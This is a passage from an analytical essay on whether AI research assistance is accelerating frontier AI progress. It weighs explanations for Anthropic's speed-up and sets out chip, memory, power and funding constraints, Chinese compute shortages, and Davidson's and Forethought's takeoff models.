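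Davidson also acknowledges that many improvements may work only at larger scales. Anthropic kept adding chips while METR measured its progress, so the speed-up does not show what would happen if it stopped adding them. Davidson thinks the absence of foreseeable bottlenecks is some evidence against this worry, but an intelligence explosion is still far from inevitable.

### One speed-up for each company

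nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration: the company got its one-time boost from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up of 2024 to coding agents, because the agents of that year were not good enough to help much. nostalgebraist sees no reason to explain Anthropic's speed-up of late 2025 differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of improvement only once. If AI assistance had added its own doubling on top of the gain from reinforcement learning, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before the speed-up, so with the same doubling it moved ahead afterwards. The speed-up is visible in public ECI scores, so this argument does not depend on METR's redacted data.

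This account explains the timing of Anthropic's gains well, and METR also attributes much of the change in late 2025 to factors other than AI. But METR, which had access to newer models and internal measurements, judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence against nostalgebraist's argument.

Reinforcement learning also can't explain the loss curves because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on it. A late start with reinforcement learning could raise Anthropic's scores, but it would not make the company's pretraining loss fall faster in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell faster well after the company had introduced reasoning models. Better pretraining methods, larger runs or both must account for the faster fall in loss.

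The explanations also lead to different predictions. If Anthropic's gain came from adopting one new method, its progress should continue at the new rate and then slow as reinforcement learning requires more compute. If AI research assistance is responsible and keeps improving, progress should continue to accelerate. OpenAI's loss curve allows a similar test, because a backlog of old research can be used only once. With less than a year of data since either change, it is too early to tell.

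### Training savings that AI has found

A few public cases show how AI can reduce the resources needed for training. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in the training of Google's Gemini models, which made the code for this step 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%.

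These two figures imply that the step took up only about 5% of training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. If efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. To speed up a takeoff noticeably, AI would have to find many such savings or much larger ones.

The saving is still useful evidence because it came from a real frontier model and improved the training of later versions of the models that AlphaEvolve uses. Google could also measure it easily because the new code did the same calculation as the old code, so a short test could show that it was faster. A new model design or dataset is much harder to test because it can change what the model learns.

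The NanoGPT competition covers more kinds of improvement, including changes to the design, the optimizer and the code. Its public record contains contributions by both people and AI agents, which METR classified in April 2026.

4o4-ai's summary of METR's analysis lists reasons for caution. An agent may have found an idea in its training data instead of inventing it. The record contains only the attempts that worked, so it does not show how many failures, or how much compute, each success required. The model has 124 million parameters and trains on eight H100 chips, so a method that helps it may not help a frontier model.

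Large ideas have appeared both early and later in the competition. The Muon optimizer, which 4o4-ai calls a breakthrough, set the third record, and a new form of attention did not appear until record 58. So an AI that ran out of easy improvements might still find a better method later, although METR's test agent made little progress after its first gains.

The newest cases are inside the companies and much harder to assess. Pachocki's remark that AI contributes ideas for pretraining suggests that OpenAI's systems now do more than speed up existing code, but it includes no figure for the savings. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that could help show how far training costs have fallen there, but Anthropic redacted them.

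## How fast chips, power and funding could grow

If better methods can't provide all the effective compute that a successor needs, more chips will have to provide the rest. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether chips take six months or three to enter service after they are sold.

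Capacity will probably grow more slowly from now on. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. A hundredfold increase would then take five years, compared with 18 years in the example from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

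The training compute of the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, faster than the supply of chips. Developers can't sustain that pace for long unless the chip supply grows faster.

### From chip factory to data centre

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for most leading AI chips on silicon discs called wafers, then mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reports that TSMC was short of capacity for both its most advanced processors and packaging in the third quarter of 2026. A new processor factory takes years to build.

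The clearest published expansion plans are for chip packaging. TSMC intends to double its capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), an earlier report by the same journalist, reports market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027 and puts the wait for new equipment at seven to nine months or more. A new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

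Doubling in two years means growing about 1.4-fold a year. The chips that developers use for large training runs have also become about 1.4 times as fast each year. Together, these trends would double the total computing power of new chips each year, which is less than the current 2.5-fold growth. Growth could be even slower, because newer processors are larger and carry more memory, so each takes up more of a wafer and more machine time. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth would require chips to improve faster than before, or other companies such as Intel and Amkor to do more of the packaging.

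Memory is scarce too. In October 2026, HardverFokusz.hu reported that the computer maker Dell expected a severe shortage until 2027. Three of the largest memory makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, have invested in Anthropic. In the announcement, published by the Singaporean state fund GIC, Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand its compute reliably.

The chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. It expects the capacity of the largest site to grow about 2.2-fold a year, from 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028.

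OpenAI's figures give an idea of how much electricity this takes. The data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over those two years, so each watt did about a third more computing every year. If all the AI chips in service at the end of 2025 were as efficient as OpenAI's, they drew about 18 gigawatts. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, AI chips would need about 400 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is enough for roughly 400 million American homes, nearly three times as many as the United States has.

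A developer can rent an existing site instead of waiting two years for a new one. Anthropic has rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting gets chips to one company quickly but doesn't add to the world's supply.

### A larger share of the world's chips

Deals like this help explain how the leading companies have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about 3-fold in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. Even with xAI and the frontier labs of Google and Meta included, their combined share was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other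 uses.

A company can't raise its share of the world's AI compute forever. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of it, and their compute grows 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep growing 4-fold a year, they would need the whole industry to do the same. A dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, so spending on chips and data centres would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests about $1 trillion as a starting point for 2027:

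| Year | Spending if compute sales grow 4-fold a year | If they grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

The $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output. The world could not afford to spend nearly a fifth of its output unless AI had greatly sped up economic growth by then, as Epoch AI also argues. Even the slower path soon costs more than the technology companies now funding most of the expansion could pay from their profits.

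Progress would continue even if spending levelled off. The stock of AI chips equals about 13 months of sales at the current rate, so another year of flat spending would slightly more than double it. Growth would then slow gradually toward 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves.

A single training run could also use a larger share of existing chips. The 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025 could have done all the computing for Grok 4 in about 15 hours. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's would occupy 1.1 million of them for three months. OpenAI alone had more than that, though such a run would have left it few chips for its users and experiments. In an emergency or under government direction, one developer could make at least one tenfold jump in training compute without waiting for new factories.

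### Paying for capacity in advance

Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so developers have to promise money long before they know what they will earn. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed on 2 November 2026 about $895.4 billion in future commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due within 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

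At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the price Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, $70.7 billion would rent about 4 million of them for a year. Anthropic had roughly 1 million at the end of 2025, so its contracts could pay for another year or so of very fast growth, but not much more. If its compute grew 4-fold again the next year, the bill would be about $190 billion, but existing commitments average only about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

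Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion. That would cover payments at that rate for about 14 months without any revenue.

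The risk is that demand falls short. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave while the commitments remain. Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it doesn't use it. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total is less firm, because the agreements either give Anthropic a right to end them or depend on conditions not yet met (AdValorem, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026). Dario Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

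Buying too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and this was the main reason for its operating loss. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026. If a self-improving AI suddenly needed ten times as many chips, it would have to bid against other buyers for a supply that could barely grow in the first few months.

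### What a shortage does to developers

China has electricity and money but too few advanced chips. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy and what equipment they can use to make their own. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips worldwide because it can't make enough for customers at home.

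Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page has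 since put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share 5.5%.

Horinger would take about six months to repeat Grok 4's training, assuming the same speed per chip at which Colossus 2 would take ten days. It also uses about twice as much electricity per unit of computing as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be about 4% of Hyperion's capacity.

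Chinese developers have got around the shortage partly by renting chips abroad, and new US restrictions threaten that. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*).

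Moonshot's figure is only a forecast of the effect of losing chips, and American companies are also making it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models. Still, Moonshot expects to slow down rather than stop. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, a developer that kept its researchers but lost three quarters of its compute would work at half its former pace. Moonshot hasn't said what share of its compute is abroad, so we can't use its forecast to confirm the formula.

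### Chips designed and built by AI

All the growth rates so far are for a chip industry run by people. AI could speed up that industry in two ways, which Forethought treats as separate feedback loops.

AI could do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips could then run more AI researchers, which could design even better chips. Existing factories can often start making a new processor design at once, but producing a useful number of chips takes many months. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer to have an effect, because the new machines must first be built and installed in factories.

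A better design improves only the chips that factories make afterwards, but this limit matters less when the stock of chips is growing fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the computing power in service is less than a year old. An AI that doubled the speed of every new chip would therefore make the total about 60% larger than it would otherwise have been within a year of the first deliveries.

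Past returns to chip research look very good. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all research inputs doubled computing per dollar about five times, compared with 1.2 times in Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for software. The chip estimate counts laboratories and equipment as well as research labour, so adding AI labour alone would achieve less. Forethought puts the chance that this chip research loop could accelerate on its own at about 65%, rising to about 75% in combination with software. It estimates that today's kind of chip could improve perhaps a hundredfold, and that the improvement could reach a millionfold if chips approached the physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing.

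AI companies may find chip research harder to automate than their own work. Much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers teach it to apprentices, and many tests need physical equipment. Competing chipmakers also repeat each other's research, and giving each of them more AI researchers would not change that.

In the second, physical loop, robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips would run more AI to design and control more robots. Factory construction is the main delay, but Forethought still considers this loop the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. It puts the chance at about 80% for this loop alone and 90% combined with the other two loops, leaving out obstacles such as regulation and war.

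At first, an industry of robots that build robots might grow no faster than today's chip industry. If the amount of compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending doubles about every 16 months. A robot industry that took two years to double would be slower. But today's growth relies on moving money from the rest of the economy, which has a limit, whereas the robot industry could keep growing until it ran short of energy or materials. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

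In its gradual scenario, software and chip design alone are not enough to make progress accelerate, so all three loops have to work together. AI improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, and much faster once the delays shrink. The scenario allows for very advanced AI, but only after a long industrial expansion.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson had tried to put hardware and software into a single forecast in 2023, in a model for the funder Open Philanthropy. It treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

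effective compute = spending on the run × computing per dollar × software efficiency

Spending on a training run can rise because the world buys more chips or because the run uses a larger share of them. Efficiency is measured against the methods of 2020. As a run's effective compute increases, the resulting AI can do a larger share of human intellectual work.

AI workers then speed up further AI progress in three ways. They add to economic output, which pays for more chips. They also add to research on chips and on software, with diminishing returns in both. The largest speed-up comes when people have almost no tasks left to do.

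Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of intellectual tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and he gave about even odds that takeoff would last less than three years. He assumed that even 2020 methods could achieve full automation with enough compute. If full automation instead depends on an idea nobody has had yet, more chips would help only by letting researchers test more ideas.

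The 10,000-fold gap gives a way to express a hardware limit in years. The table below leaves out Davidson's feedback loops and combines a rate of growth in chips with a rate of improvement in methods. It assumes that the largest run always takes the same length of time and, except in the first row, uses a constant share of the world's chips.

| Compute available for the largest run | Methods stop improving | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 2.5 times as fast as that |
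|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5-fold a year, as since 2020 | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, with chip sales | 10 years | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Spending on chips stays flat, but chips keep improving | 21 years | 5.6 years | 2.7 years |
| No new chips | never | 8.4 years | 3.4 years |

The first column shows the takeoff in the objection from rising cost. Ten years is probably too short for it, because spending would have to grow about 176-fold, from $1 trillion a year to more than the world's current annual output.

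With ordinary progress in methods, the supply of chips matters much less. The same step would take 5.6 years instead of 4.6 if spending stopped growing, and 8.4 years if there were no new chips. But if AI made efficiency gains 2.5 times as fast as today's researchers do, a developer with no new chips would get there in 3.4 years, more than a year sooner than today's researchers would with chip sales growing at their current rate.
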